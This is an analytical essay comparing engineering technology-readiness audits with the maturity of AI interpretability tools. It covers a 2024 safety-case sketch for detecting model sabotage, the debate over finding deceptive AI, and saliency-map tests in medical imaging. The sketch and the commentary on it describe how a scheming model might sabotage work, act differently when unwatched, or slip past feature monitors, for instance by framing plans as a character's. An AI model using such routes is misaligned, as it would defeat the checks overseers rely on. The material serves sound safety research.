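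Some of these differences were essential to the Navy's plan. The propulsor's shaft has to last 12 years, and a shipyard has to be able to replace it within four months. Faster maintenance is part of the reason the Navy believes 12 new submarines can do the work of 14 old ones. The Virginia class's good record is evidence that the general design works, but much weaker evidence that the new shaft will last 12 years.

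GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) describes the case of the Crusader, a mobile artillery system that the Army began developing in 1994. In 2002 GAO found that the Army had overestimated the maturity of the system's critical technologies and was risking higher costs, delays and poorer performance by committing to product development too soon. The Army had also failed to list all of the critical technologies, which the Department of Defense attributed partly to its long experience with some of them.

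Experience with an old design cannot replace a test of whatever has changed, although engineers who have built propulsors for decades will probably build the next one better than newcomers would. In the guide, GAO therefore tells assessors to treat an established technology as potentially critical again if its form, fit, function or manufacturing process changes, or if it will operate in a different environment. By that rule, a probe that worked on one language model would need a new assessment before a company used it on the next, because the new model's activations are a different environment.

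### Raters who need approval

Under the department's rules, a programme manager proposes the list of critical technologies and, with the approval of senior officials, chooses the experts who will assess them. The Columbia team consisted of the Navy's own programme managers and technical staff. A Pentagon research office outside the Navy then made a separate assessment, but it relied heavily on the Navy's, so it could easily miss a technology that the Navy had left off its list.

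The auditors attributed the Columbia team's omissions to its narrow definition and did not accuse it of bias. But managers often have a reason to rate a technology generously. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) explains that a weapons programme needed funding for the current year and the six years after it. A manager who asked for one more year to sort out a difficult technology could lose the money for the next phase, and with it support for the whole programme. Accepting the technology and hoping it matured in time could be safer for the manager's career and budget.

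Researchers also had a reason to hand technologies over early, because their laboratories usually had only enough money to reach about level 5, while weapons programmes had much larger budgets. Commercial firms in the study gave their product managers more freedom to refuse a technology. At Ford, for instance, the team developing a new Jaguar rejected a night vision system as too expensive, even though it had reached level 8.

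Optimism also affected the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System, a joint military and civilian weather satellite programme. GAO recounts in its 2020 guide that the Departments of Defense and Commerce committed to building the satellites when only 1 of 14 critical technologies was mature. Further testing by the contractor then showed that one technology was less mature than previously thought. GAO blamed the later cost increases and delays on immature technology combined with optimistic cost estimates.

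A low rating is of little use if the programme carries on regardless. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme was supposed to produce 14 weapon systems and a network to connect them. In March 2008, after five years and $12 billion, GAO reported that 42 of the programme's 44 critical technologies were still immature. The programme was then halfway through its planned schedule and budget, and it continued until it was cancelled in 2011. The auditors listed technical problems, cost, the Army's acquisition strategy and weak oversight among the causes.

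### How well ratings predict cost and delay

The cases above show that ratings can be wrong, but not how useful a careful rating is to a decision-maker. In its 1999 study, GAO looked at 23 technologies, 19 from five military programmes and four from commercial firms. GAO asked each technology's managers what readiness level the technology had reached when it entered a programme or product. The answers ranged from 2 to 9.

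The auditors gave figures for cost growth and delay up to that point for only four of the products. Key technologies for the Comanche were still immature at the time, so its figures were not final:

| Product | Levels of the technologies at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition, a weapon against tanks | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
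| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

The anti-tank weapon was meant to find vehicles by their sound. Its acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies when the programme began, and the Army did not build a prototype of it until more than six years later.

The study was not a strong test of this pattern. Managers rated their technologies in hindsight, when many already knew how well the project was going. GAO chose commercial firms for their success, but chose military programmes both with and without problems. In the table, both products that met their targets were commercial and both that missed them were military. Commercial firms also launch a product later in its development, after the technology is finished, so earlier delays do not count against them.

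The auditors also noted that the Comanche's overruns had many causes, including changes to its funding and scope. A comparison within the programme is more convincing, because the same managers and budget cuts affected all its parts. The engine and rotor started at level 5 and contributed little to the overruns. The infrared sensor and the integrated electronics started at level 3, were still at level 5 or below about ten years later, and contributed to the overruns.

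Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, used a larger sample of 28 NASA programmes. They compared each programme's readiness level at the start with its schedule slippage, which they defined as:

slippage = (final duration − initial estimate) / initial estimate × 100%

A programme that planned to take 50 months and took 60 therefore slipped by 20 percent. The average slippage was 78 percent for programmes that started at level 4, 57 percent at level 5, 20 percent at level 6, 19 percent at level 7 and 7 percent at level 8. Dubos and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages:

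average slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level)

The result is a fraction, so 0.29 means 29 percent. On this curve, each additional level reduces the expected slippage by about 43 percent. The curve explains 94 percent of the variation among five averages, but individual programmes differed much more. At every level, including level 4, at least one programme finished almost on time. The curve for the worst cases is about two and a half times as high as the curve for the averages.

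Dubos and colleagues used these results to calculate how much extra time a manager should allow. They assumed that slippage at each level follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and estimated its standard deviation as a quarter of the range. At level 6, the average slippage is about 29 percent and the standard deviation about 17 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, a manager would add 29 + 0.84 × 17, or about 43 percent, to the initial schedule estimate. The group acknowledged that it had too little data to check the bell-curve assumption. In *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, Conrow (2011) later commented on the group's claims about probability distributions and schedule risk.

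A spacecraft has many parts, but Dubos and colleagues gave each programme a single level by averaging the parts' levels, weighted by cost, and rounding down. If parts at level 8 account for 95 percent of a spacecraft's cost and one part at level 2 accounts for the rest, the weighted average is 7.7 and the programme counts as level 7. Under NASA's weakest-link rule, it would be rated no higher than 2. Dubos and colleagues argued that cheap parts are either unimportant or already mature. That may often be true of spacecraft, but a safety argument can still depend on a cheap part.

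Both studies suggest that low readiness levels tend to come before delays, and the NASA figures suggest that much of the benefit comes from reaching level 6. But projects that use immature technology may also be more ambitious, and might have run late anyway. Neither study measured whether the finished products were safe.

An immature motor usually fails a test eventually, and someone has to pay to fix it. But if an immature interpretability probe misses a model's hidden goal, the model may still be released on time and under budget. Researchers therefore could not use delays to judge readiness ratings for interpretability methods, and would instead need to test the methods on models with planted hidden goals.

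### What people who use the levels worry about

Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, asked engineers and managers which of fifteen problems with the levels were most serious. Olechowski's group had collected these problems in earlier interviews. The survey went to about 5,370 members of a professional society for systems engineers and to some online groups. The team received 190 responses, of which 167 were usable and 113 were complete enough for the ranking.

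Each respondent saw fifteen sets of five difficulties and chose the most and least critical in each set. Each respondent's score for a difficulty was the number of times they chose it as most critical minus the number of times they chose it as least critical, and could range from −5 to 5. The difficulties with the highest average scores were integrating components (1.83), the maturity of the interfaces between them (1.47), changes to a system or its environment (1.30) and the lack of a measure for the whole system (0.88).

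These answers fit the audits fairly well. The Navy left integration risk out of its Columbia assessment, and the propulsor was an old idea in a new system. Respondents were less worried about subjective ratings, which came ninth with a score of 0.15, but they disagreed about them, choosing the issue as most critical 123 times and as least critical 106 times. About two-thirds of the usable responses came from people in leadership positions, who may be less likely to notice bias in ratings that their own organisations produce. Because the survey drew so few replies, all from people who chose to take part, it is useful as a list of complaints but does not measure how often ratings are wrong.

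### GAO's rules for a sound assessment

The 2020 guide is GAO's attempt to prevent these errors. More than 180 experts contributed to it, and the auditors considered over 400 comments on a draft from 2016. GAO published it in January 2020 and reissued it with revisions the following month. It asks for four qualities in an assessment:

- A **credible** assessment takes account of what the technology has to do, the environment it will work in and the other systems it will affect.
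- An **objective** one relies on trustworthy evidence and on judgements free from bias and outside influence.
- A **reliable** one follows a disciplined process that another team could repeat.
- A **useful** one gives decision-makers enough detail, early enough for them to act on it.

Most of the practical rules concern the list of critical technologies, because a mistake there affects everything that follows. GAO offers two sets of questions. The technical questions include whether the technology is new or modified, whether it has to exceed what it has already demonstrated, and whether it could interfere with other systems. The other questions include whether the technology affects a functional requirement, and whether gaps in understanding it could affect cost, schedule or performance. If the answer to at least one question in each set is yes, the team should consider adding the technology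 to the list.

The Columbia's propulsor would qualify because it is a modified design and the submarine's performance depends on it. The team must also record why it left other technologies out, so that a later reader can challenge a reason such as "not a technology development effort". But the guide warns that listing too many technologies can take money and attention away from the ones that need the most work.

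Before the assessment begins, the team and the programme manager agree on what evidence will be enough. Before assigning a level, the team checks that the test object and test conditions were suitable. The report should include dissenting views and a written response from management, and it should reach decision-makers before they commit money. If a technology is immature, decision-makers can look for an alternative, plan more development or revise the estimates of cost and risk.

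GAO generally recommends an assessment team of three to five experts from outside the programme, with documented qualifications and signed statements of independence. Project staff can do less formal assessments for their own use, but not to support major funding decisions. If a field has too few independent experts, an outside board can review the team's work. This could well be necessary for interpretability, which is a young field.

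An obvious weakness of the rules is that the programme manager usually still recruits the team. A signed statement may discourage open conflicts of interest, but a manager could choose experts known to be optimistic. The guide also rests mainly on case studies and agreement among practitioners. To support its claim that the levels predict success, it reprints the 1999 results for the four products, but it does not compare programmes that followed its rules with those that did not.

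A sound rating also goes out of date. The experts whom GAO consulted thought a rating remains valid for one to six months, depending on the technology and how quickly it changes.

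## The 2024 sketch of a safety case based on interpretability

NASA and GAO expect assessors to know what a technology has to do before they rate it. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), by Roger Grosse of Anthropic, contains one of the few detailed specifications for interpretability. It sets out parts of a safety case for a hypothetical future model. One of the three sketches uses interpretability as its main evidence. Another relies on limiting the harm that a hostile model could do, and the third on checking whether training rewards deception.

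ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) was Anthropic's category for models that could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that could replicate or do AI research on their own. Grosse presented the sketches as hypothetical examples, not company policy, and thought none of them fully dealt with the risk that a model would sabotage its developer's safety work.

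At ASL-4, a developer can no longer defend a model by showing that it is incapable of causing a catastrophe. A model capable of sabotage could also deliberately underperform on capability tests. Anthropic had anticipated this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines the levels. The policy's early thoughts on ASL-4 called for enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and model evaluations to make an "affirmative case" that Anthropic's models would not try to undermine safety measures. Grosse worked out what interpretability might contribute to such a case. Other researchers then criticised the details in comments on *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* on the forum LessWrong.

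### The claims in the sketch

Grosse wrote the sketch as if it were a finished safety case, so it describes hypothetical experiments as ones that "we ran". Its central claim is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering a monitor and a detailed analysis of the session.

The monitor would track the model's features while people use it. Researchers would train a sparse autoencoder, or something similar, and pick out the features associated with deception, malign planning and harmful intent. Features of high concern, such as "intent to carry out a harmful plan", should almost never be active. If they became active more than a handful of times in internal or external deployment, Anthropic would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. Features of medium concern are a problem only in some contexts. A "deception" feature, for example, can be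 active for innocent reasons, such as when the model is playing a dishonest car salesman.

The rule for features of high concern requires an extremely low false alarm rate. If a model handles a million sessions a day and "a handful" means five, the monitor could raise no more than five false alarms a year across 365 million sessions, or one per 73 million.

Grosse also claims that the model cannot behave one way in tests and another in deployment without being caught. To check this, researchers would steer features related to truth until the model was confident that it was being tested, or that nobody was watching, and see whether its behaviour changed. A sleeper agent might write secure code when it believed it was being tested and insecure code when it believed nobody was watching.

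This experiment needs a feature for what the model itself believes, which may be hard to separate from its representations of what users or fictional characters believe. Even with the right feature, activating it on the sentence "I am not being monitored" might not make the model believe the sentence. One LessWrong commenter questioned whether the sketch needed this claim, since the monitor runs during deployment and should catch sabotage there. The claim would still matter if other parts of the safety case relied on test results.

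Another claim in the sketch is that the model cannot hide from the monitor. If developers penalised the model whenever its "harmful plan" feature became active, training might teach it to make the same plans with different activations. Grosse therefore proposed never using the monitored features in training. Without such training, Grosse considered it implausible that a model could work out how to manipulate its activations on the first attempt. Grosse marked this as an assumption that a real safety case would have to justify, and had no clear picture of what the justification would look like.

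One commenter suggested a way to start testing this by asking a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, then checking whether larger models do this better. The ban on training with the features is also harder to keep than it sounds. If a team trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, it has selected for evasion without using the features in training.

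Finally, Grosse would test the whole method by having one team try to produce models, such as sleeper agents, that misbehave in a particular context but pass all the checks. Grosse acknowledged that such models might not resemble ones that became misaligned in realistic ways.

### Finding features that are almost never active

The interpretability researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find features of high concern. Under Grosse's rule, such features must rarely be active in ordinary use, or the company would keep withdrawing sound models. But a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and researchers usually label a feature by reading passages in which it is active. An autoencoder trained on harmless conversations may have no feature for "intent to carry out a harmful plan", or may have one that nobody can label.

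Researchers would therefore need examples from outside ordinary use. Grosse proposed looking at which features become active when researchers instruct the model to be misaligned or disturb it until it is. Goldowsky-Dill went through several possible sources, and all of them have drawbacks:

- **Instructions to misbehave.** A developer wants the model to refuse catastrophic requests, and a model that refuses may never form the harmful plan.
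- **Transcripts of harmful behaviour from elsewhere.** Researchers can record the model's activations as it processes them, but reading about sabotage may produce different activations from committing it.
- **The model before safety training.** It may misbehave more readily, but its features may not carry over to the finished model.
- **Steering.** Researchers had already used a related technique to bring out the hidden behaviour of sleeper agents. It was unclear, though, how to train an autoencoder on a steered model and then apply its features to the same model without steering.

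All of these depend on features transferring from artificial situations to real deployment. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to make this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. Features of medium concern are easier to test because harmless examples exist. For example, researchers could find a deception feature while the model plays a car salesman or a party game that involves lying, and then test whether the feature is also active when the model vouches for code with a hidden backdoor.

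Grosse replied that finding features of high concern was an open problem and might be impossible. If no single feature was reliable enough, a circuit or a combination of features might be. For example, the monitor could raise an alarm when a "harmful plan" feature was active and a feature attributing the thoughts to a fictional character was not. This would reduce false alarms from people writing thrillers. However, it would not supply the missing examples, and the monitor would miss real sabotage if a model could carry it out while representing it as the act of a character.

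The same shortage affects validation. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could make artificial test models by poisoning training data, but that a realistic schemer would be much harder to produce. Developers could study the first real schemer they caught, but they would have to survive its schemes and catch it by some other means.

### Routes to sabotage without a known feature

If researchers find suitable features, Grosse's evidence that sabotage depends on them is that deactivating them stops the harmful behaviour in every planted test model. As a LessWrong commenter objected, this is some evidence that the features contribute to sabotage, but the central claim requires them to be necessary for it. A model might sabotage a code review through a feature for deceiving the user, or through one for treating a flaw as too minor to mention. If all the planted test models used the deception feature,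 the experiment would succeed, but the monitor would still miss sabotage that used the other one. The commenter expected the evidence to weaken as models became more capable and found more ways to cause harm.

An intervention can also work for a reason researchers did not intend. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave an example in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had replaced the old fact. But when a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. Nanda took this to mean that the edit had drowned out the old fact without removing it. Similarly, deactivating a "harmful plan" feature might stop sabotage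 by damaging the model's ability to plan anything, in which case the feature would be a poor sign of harmful intent.

The best defence of the central claim in the LessWrong discussion came from a commenter who set two conditions. The feature must be necessary for sabotage in every case in a diverse and realistic set of planted test models, and researchers must find it with very little tuning on those cases. The second condition guards against a feature that fits only the test models. If both held, the commenter would be more than 80 percent confident that the monitor would catch any particular attempt by an ASL-4 schemer. Combined with convincing proof of guilt and a shutdown, that would reduce the risk more than fivefold. This is a strong argument for using such a monitor, but the commenter doubted that anyone would find a feature that met the conditions, and worried about false alarms.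 The planted models might also coordinate to route their sabotage through one feature during the tests, though the commenter thought this would be hard at ASL-4.

Grosse's sketch has only three planted test models. Another commenter guessed that even after succeeding on all three, the monitor would have roughly a one in three chance of failing completely in deployment. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from few trials, gives a one in five chance of failure on the next model. That assumes the next model is like the first three, so a higher estimate is reasonable for a model whose misalignment arose naturally. With so few test models, a weak monitor could also pass by chance. One that catches only 70 percent of flawed models would catch all three about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

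The same commenter noticed that the argument also needs two claims Grosse did not state, that analysts will reliably recognise extreme misbehaviour when they examine a flagged session and that they will stop it before it does harm. Timing matters because the company withdraws the model only after more than a handful of activations. If one session is enough to plant a backdoor in the company's own software, analysts have to find it after the first alarm.

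### Amodei's forecast and Nanda's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He set the goal of a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expected such tests to be a key part of how Anthropic would release its most capable models, such as those at ASL-4.

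Amodei compared behavioural tests for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody would rely on them. An experiment at Anthropic also showed signs of practical progress. One team planted a flaw in a model, and several others tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of those teams made good use of interpretability tools.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He himself bet strongly that within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035, it would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. The essay also warned that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On this timeline, such systems could arrive years before a reliable way to examine them, which is why Amodei wanted to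 speed up the research.

Even if Anthropic met the 2027 goal, this would not establish Grosse's central claim, because a method could detect most problems and still miss sabotage, which a capable model has a reason to hide. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, researchers had found at most about 3 percent of the model's concepts. Amodei opposed laws mandating such scans at that stage because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do.

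Weeks later, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current lines of research would not produce highly reliable ways to check or monitor superintelligent systems. Interpretability methods make errors, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing to check them against. It is especially hard to prove with these methods that deception is absent, so developers learn much more from finding a trace of it than from finding none. Wiblin pointed out to Nanda that a new model might also deceive in a way that leaves traces researchers had not learned to recognise.

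Nanda applied the same standard to behavioural tests, which a sufficiently intelligent model could evade. He thought people often come to see interpretability as the only reliable way to find deception because they scrutinise the weaknesses of behavioural tests more closely than those of interpretability. He wanted developers to combine several imperfect safeguards, and told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI even "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful.

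A second safeguard adds more when it catches models that the first one misses. Two safeguards that each miss 30 percent of deceptive models would together miss 9 percent if their failures were independent, but 30 percent if both missed the same ones. Interpretability is therefore most valuable alongside behavioural tests if it still works on models that recognise those tests.

Nanda's conclusion is about superintelligent systems. An ASL-4 model could be far less capable, so the conclusion does not rule out Grosse's argument as applied to a weaker model.

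A clear positive finding might not be enough either. In a reply to Nanda's post on the Alignment Forum, one researcher doubted that evidence from a model's internals would persuade other people that the model was deceptive. Grosse's rule would require a company to withdraw its best model because of feature activations in a few sessions. Managers with a lot to lose would have good reason to question whether the features' labels were accurate.

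### What safety engineers found missing

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, complain that AI safety cases rely too heavily on testing the finished model. Engineers in established industries first identify the hazards, then remove those they can and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. They record the remaining risk, and a named person or organisation decides whether to accept it. The usual UK standard is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. This work continues until the system goes out of service.

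Grosse's sketch looks incomplete by that standard because it mainly describes how Anthropic would detect sabotage, with little about how training made sabotage less likely. Its central claim, that the model "will be unable" to commit sabotage unnoticed, is also absolute. An engineer would expect an estimate of how often the monitor fails and a decision about who accepts that risk. Anthropic later prepared a risk report on a real model, and Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) described practical constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

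The criticism does not fully fit the sketch, because Grosse included monitoring after release and a rule for withdrawing the model, and the ban on training with monitored features applies during development. The engineers' alternative also leaves the hardest question about interpretability open. In Feakins and colleagues' example of a safety argument covering deceptive models, one piece of evidence is that interpretability techniques found signs of evaluation awareness in fewer than X percent of examples. Their diagram has no claim about how reliably those techniques detect such awareness, so a low figure would be hard to interpret.

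### What a method would have to do

Grosse's argument does not depend on sparse autoencoders. Another monitor, such as a probe, could take their place if it met the same requirements. For the particular model that a company wants to release, the method would have to:

- detect harmful intent even though ordinary use provides almost no examples of it;
- respond to every route to sabotage that the safety case covers, including routes that none of the planted test models used;
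- raise almost no false alarms over a year of real use, including from fiction and role-play;
- keep working if the model knows about the monitor and has a reason to evade it;
- stay out of training, and out of decisions about which version of the model to keep;
- show whether the model behaves differently when it believes that nobody is watching;
- give analysts enough information to recognise sabotage and stop it before it does harm;
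- have a known detection rate, measured on many realistic planted test models made by people who were trying to defeat it.

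## Saliency maps in medical imaging

Saliency maps came into wide use before researchers had tested them thoroughly. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly had the most influence on a model's prediction. By 2020, many medical imaging studies used these maps to justify a model's predictions from X-rays or eye scans. When researchers tested the maps, they found that some popular versions revealed very little about the model.

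### Making a map from gradients

An image classifier computes a score for each category it can recognise, such as "dog" or "pneumonia". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank an image's pixels by their influence on one of these scores. This is easy for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, because pixels with larger weights matter more. A deep network is not linear, but for small changes to a particular image I₀ it behaves roughly as if it were. The weights of that approximation are the gradient of the score S:

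w = ∂S/∂I, calculated at I₀

Each number in w measures how fast the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. The map shows the absolute value of each number. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and the map uses the largest absolute value.

Raw gradient maps tend to be speckled. They can also miss important pixels, because a score that has levelled off hardly responds to small changes. Researchers developed several variants to deal with these problems:

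- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network, which produces much cleaner pictures.
- Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels.

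*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains Grad-CAM in three steps. The activations in a late layer form a stack of small grids. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse heat map, which software stretches to fit the original image.

### Why the maps looked ready

Simonyan and colleagues needed only one backward pass through a trained network to produce a saliency map, and nobody had to outline objects by hand. This saves a lot of time in medicine, where radiologists would have to draw the outlines.

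There was also some early evidence that the maps worked. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 image recognition contest, which allowed five guesses per image. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, but they had not trained their network to locate anything. They also did better than their own entry from the year before (50.0 percent), which they had trained for the task. The maps therefore often pointed to the right object. This was weaker evidence that they showed what the network had used, because the main object in a photograph is usually the most conspicuous thing in it.

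Doctors also liked the maps. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* says the maps appealed because they let a physician see whether a model focused on the same areas as a human would. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) mentions a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation. Some researchers used this kind of approval as a check. In a 2024 chest X-ray study, *Quantitative evaluation model of variable diagnosis for chest X-ray images*, the team made Grad-CAM maps for two conditions and had physicians judge whether the highlighted areas were appropriate.

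A physician can judge whether a highlighted area is a sensible place to look for a disease, but cannot tell whether the model used that area. People claimed that saliency maps were mature because they mistook a map's plausibility to a viewer for evidence that it was accurate about the model.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used two simple tests to separate the plausibility of saliency maps from their accuracy. Both are based on the idea that an explanation of a model should change if the model changes.

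The weight test took a network that recognised objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working backwards from the layers nearest the output. New maps were drawn at each step. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on a set of training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Its guesses on new images were no better than chance. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. In their medical example, an explanation that stays the same after someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses in a set of CT scans cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

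Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. In the weight test, their maps for an image of a small bird hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. In the label test, the guided backpropagation map changed but still highlighted most of the digit.

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the bird's outline remained visible after many steps of scrambling. But the signs of the values, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the prediction, became random almost as soon as the scrambling began. A person looking at the pictures could easily miss this change, though a computer comparing the signed values would detect it at once.

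A method that fails these tests could give a doctor nearly the same picture for a working model and a broken one, so the doctor could not use it to tell them apart. Adebayo and colleagues found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. An outline of a bird seems like a good explanation for the answer "bird" because the viewer already knows which part of the picture is the bird.

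Adebayo and colleagues also worked out where the outlines come from. Gradient × input multiplies the image into the map, so the image shows through regardless of the gradients. For other methods, they analysed a one-layer network that applies the same small filter across the image. The gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and a line appears on the map even if the filter is random. They suggested that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but did not prove it.

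### How much the tests prove

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the images, rather than the methods, might have caused the failures. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so even an untrained network has little else to respond to. The maps for a trained and an untrained network could therefore look alike and both be correct.

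They therefore designed tasks where they knew what a correct map should show. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to pictures of digits, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. In their examples, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the relevant object, and the maps clearly differed from those of an untrained network.

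This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. But Yona and Greenfeld showed example maps instead of scoring large numbers of them, and their result does not help a doctor when a trained and an untrained network produce the same map for an ordinary image. They agreed that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output does not depend on it. They worried more broadly that the weight test may be too easy, since both methods passed on the new tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, also treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Even a program that converted a model's weights into meaningless static would pass it.

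Some saliency methods have passed harder tests. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) covers methods that learn which parts of an image to hide. They passed the weight test and remove-and-retrain, in which researchers delete each map's highest-ranked pixels from the training images and train a new classifier on what is left. The new classifier's accuracy fell steeply, so the deleted pixels must have contained useful information. However, this shows only that the new classifier needed those pixels, and the original one may have relied on others.

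Researchers have since applied the same kind of randomisation test to sparse autoencoders.

### Chest X-rays and a mask that ignores the patient

Arun, Adebayo and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one for pneumonia. Experts had marked the diseased areas, so the team could score how well each map located them. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high if a map highlights the diseased pixels and few others.

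The stronger of the two baselines was a network trained specifically to locate the disease. The other was the average of all the experts' markings in the training and validation images, which gives every patient the same mask regardless of their X-ray.

| What located the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate it | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
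| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, was the only saliency method that beat the average mask, but it failed the weight test on both collections. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM passed the weight test on both collections but were no better than the mask. On the pneumonia images, two methods located the disease better when the network's weights were random than when the network was trained.

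Guided backpropagation failed the weight-scrambling test in 2018 but passed it in the study by Arun and colleagues, which may be partly because the pass mark was different. They counted a method as passing if scrambling the weights changed its saliency map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray did. Chest X-rays look much alike, so this may be an easy standard to meet. A pass on this test, like a NASA readiness level, means little without its test conditions.

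The team also trained the same type of network twice and compared the two sets of maps. On the pneumothorax images, the similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, where 1 means identical. Two copies of a network trained to locate the disease scored 0.976. A hospital that retrained its classifier could therefore get quite a different map for the same patient. Both maps could still correctly show what their networks relied on, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of an image.

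The location scores have a similar weakness. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier might learn to recognise the tube. An accurate map would then highlight the tube and get a low score for missing the lung. The results are strong evidence against using saliency maps to find disease, but weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the model.

### Comparison with radiologists

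Harvard Medical School reports on a larger comparison, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta and published in 2022. It covered seven saliency methods and ten conditions commonly diagnosed from chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined the conditions on the test images to provide the reference answers. Three others did the same independently, so the researchers could compare the maps with the normal disagreement between experts.

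Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was still 24 percent lower than the radiologists' on average. It also did 29 percent worse than the radiologists when the test was whether the map's highest point fell inside the outline. It did worst on small or irregular shapes, and for lung lesions its overlap was 76 percent lower. Low resolution may be part of the reason, because Grad-CAM's heat map was usually a 14 by 14 grid stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered roughly 140 pixels in each direction. For two conditions, however, Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists'.

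The classifier was excellent at detecting medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes, yet the highest point of the saliency map was on the device only about 36 percent of the time. The classifier may have relied on something that often appears alongside a device, or it may have used the device and the map was wrong. The researchers acknowledged that their test could not distinguish between these explanations. To do so, they would have needed to know what the classifier was using, as Yona and Greenfeld did for their artificial tasks. In AI safety, test models with planted behaviours provide this knowledge.

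### What saliency maps are still used for

Barez and colleagues conclude that saliency methods are helpful for triage, debugging and initial audits, but are not enough by themselves to explain a model's internal computation. Debugging is a reasonable use because developers can check what they find. If a map highlights the hospital's name in the corner of an X-ray, they can crop it out and see whether the prediction changes. If a map highlights the lung, the model may still also rely on the name.

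Medical researchers have been slow to raise their standards. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 review, covers 14 studies that used various explanation methods. Grad-CAM and related methods were still the most common, often because they are easy to add to an existing classifier. Five studies judged their explanations only by whether they looked plausible, seven measured them on the study's own data, and two tested them on outside data. None measured whether the explanations affected the work of the people reading the scans. Arun and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that did, in which saliency maps did not improve clinicians' performance beyond what the model's prediction alone achieved.

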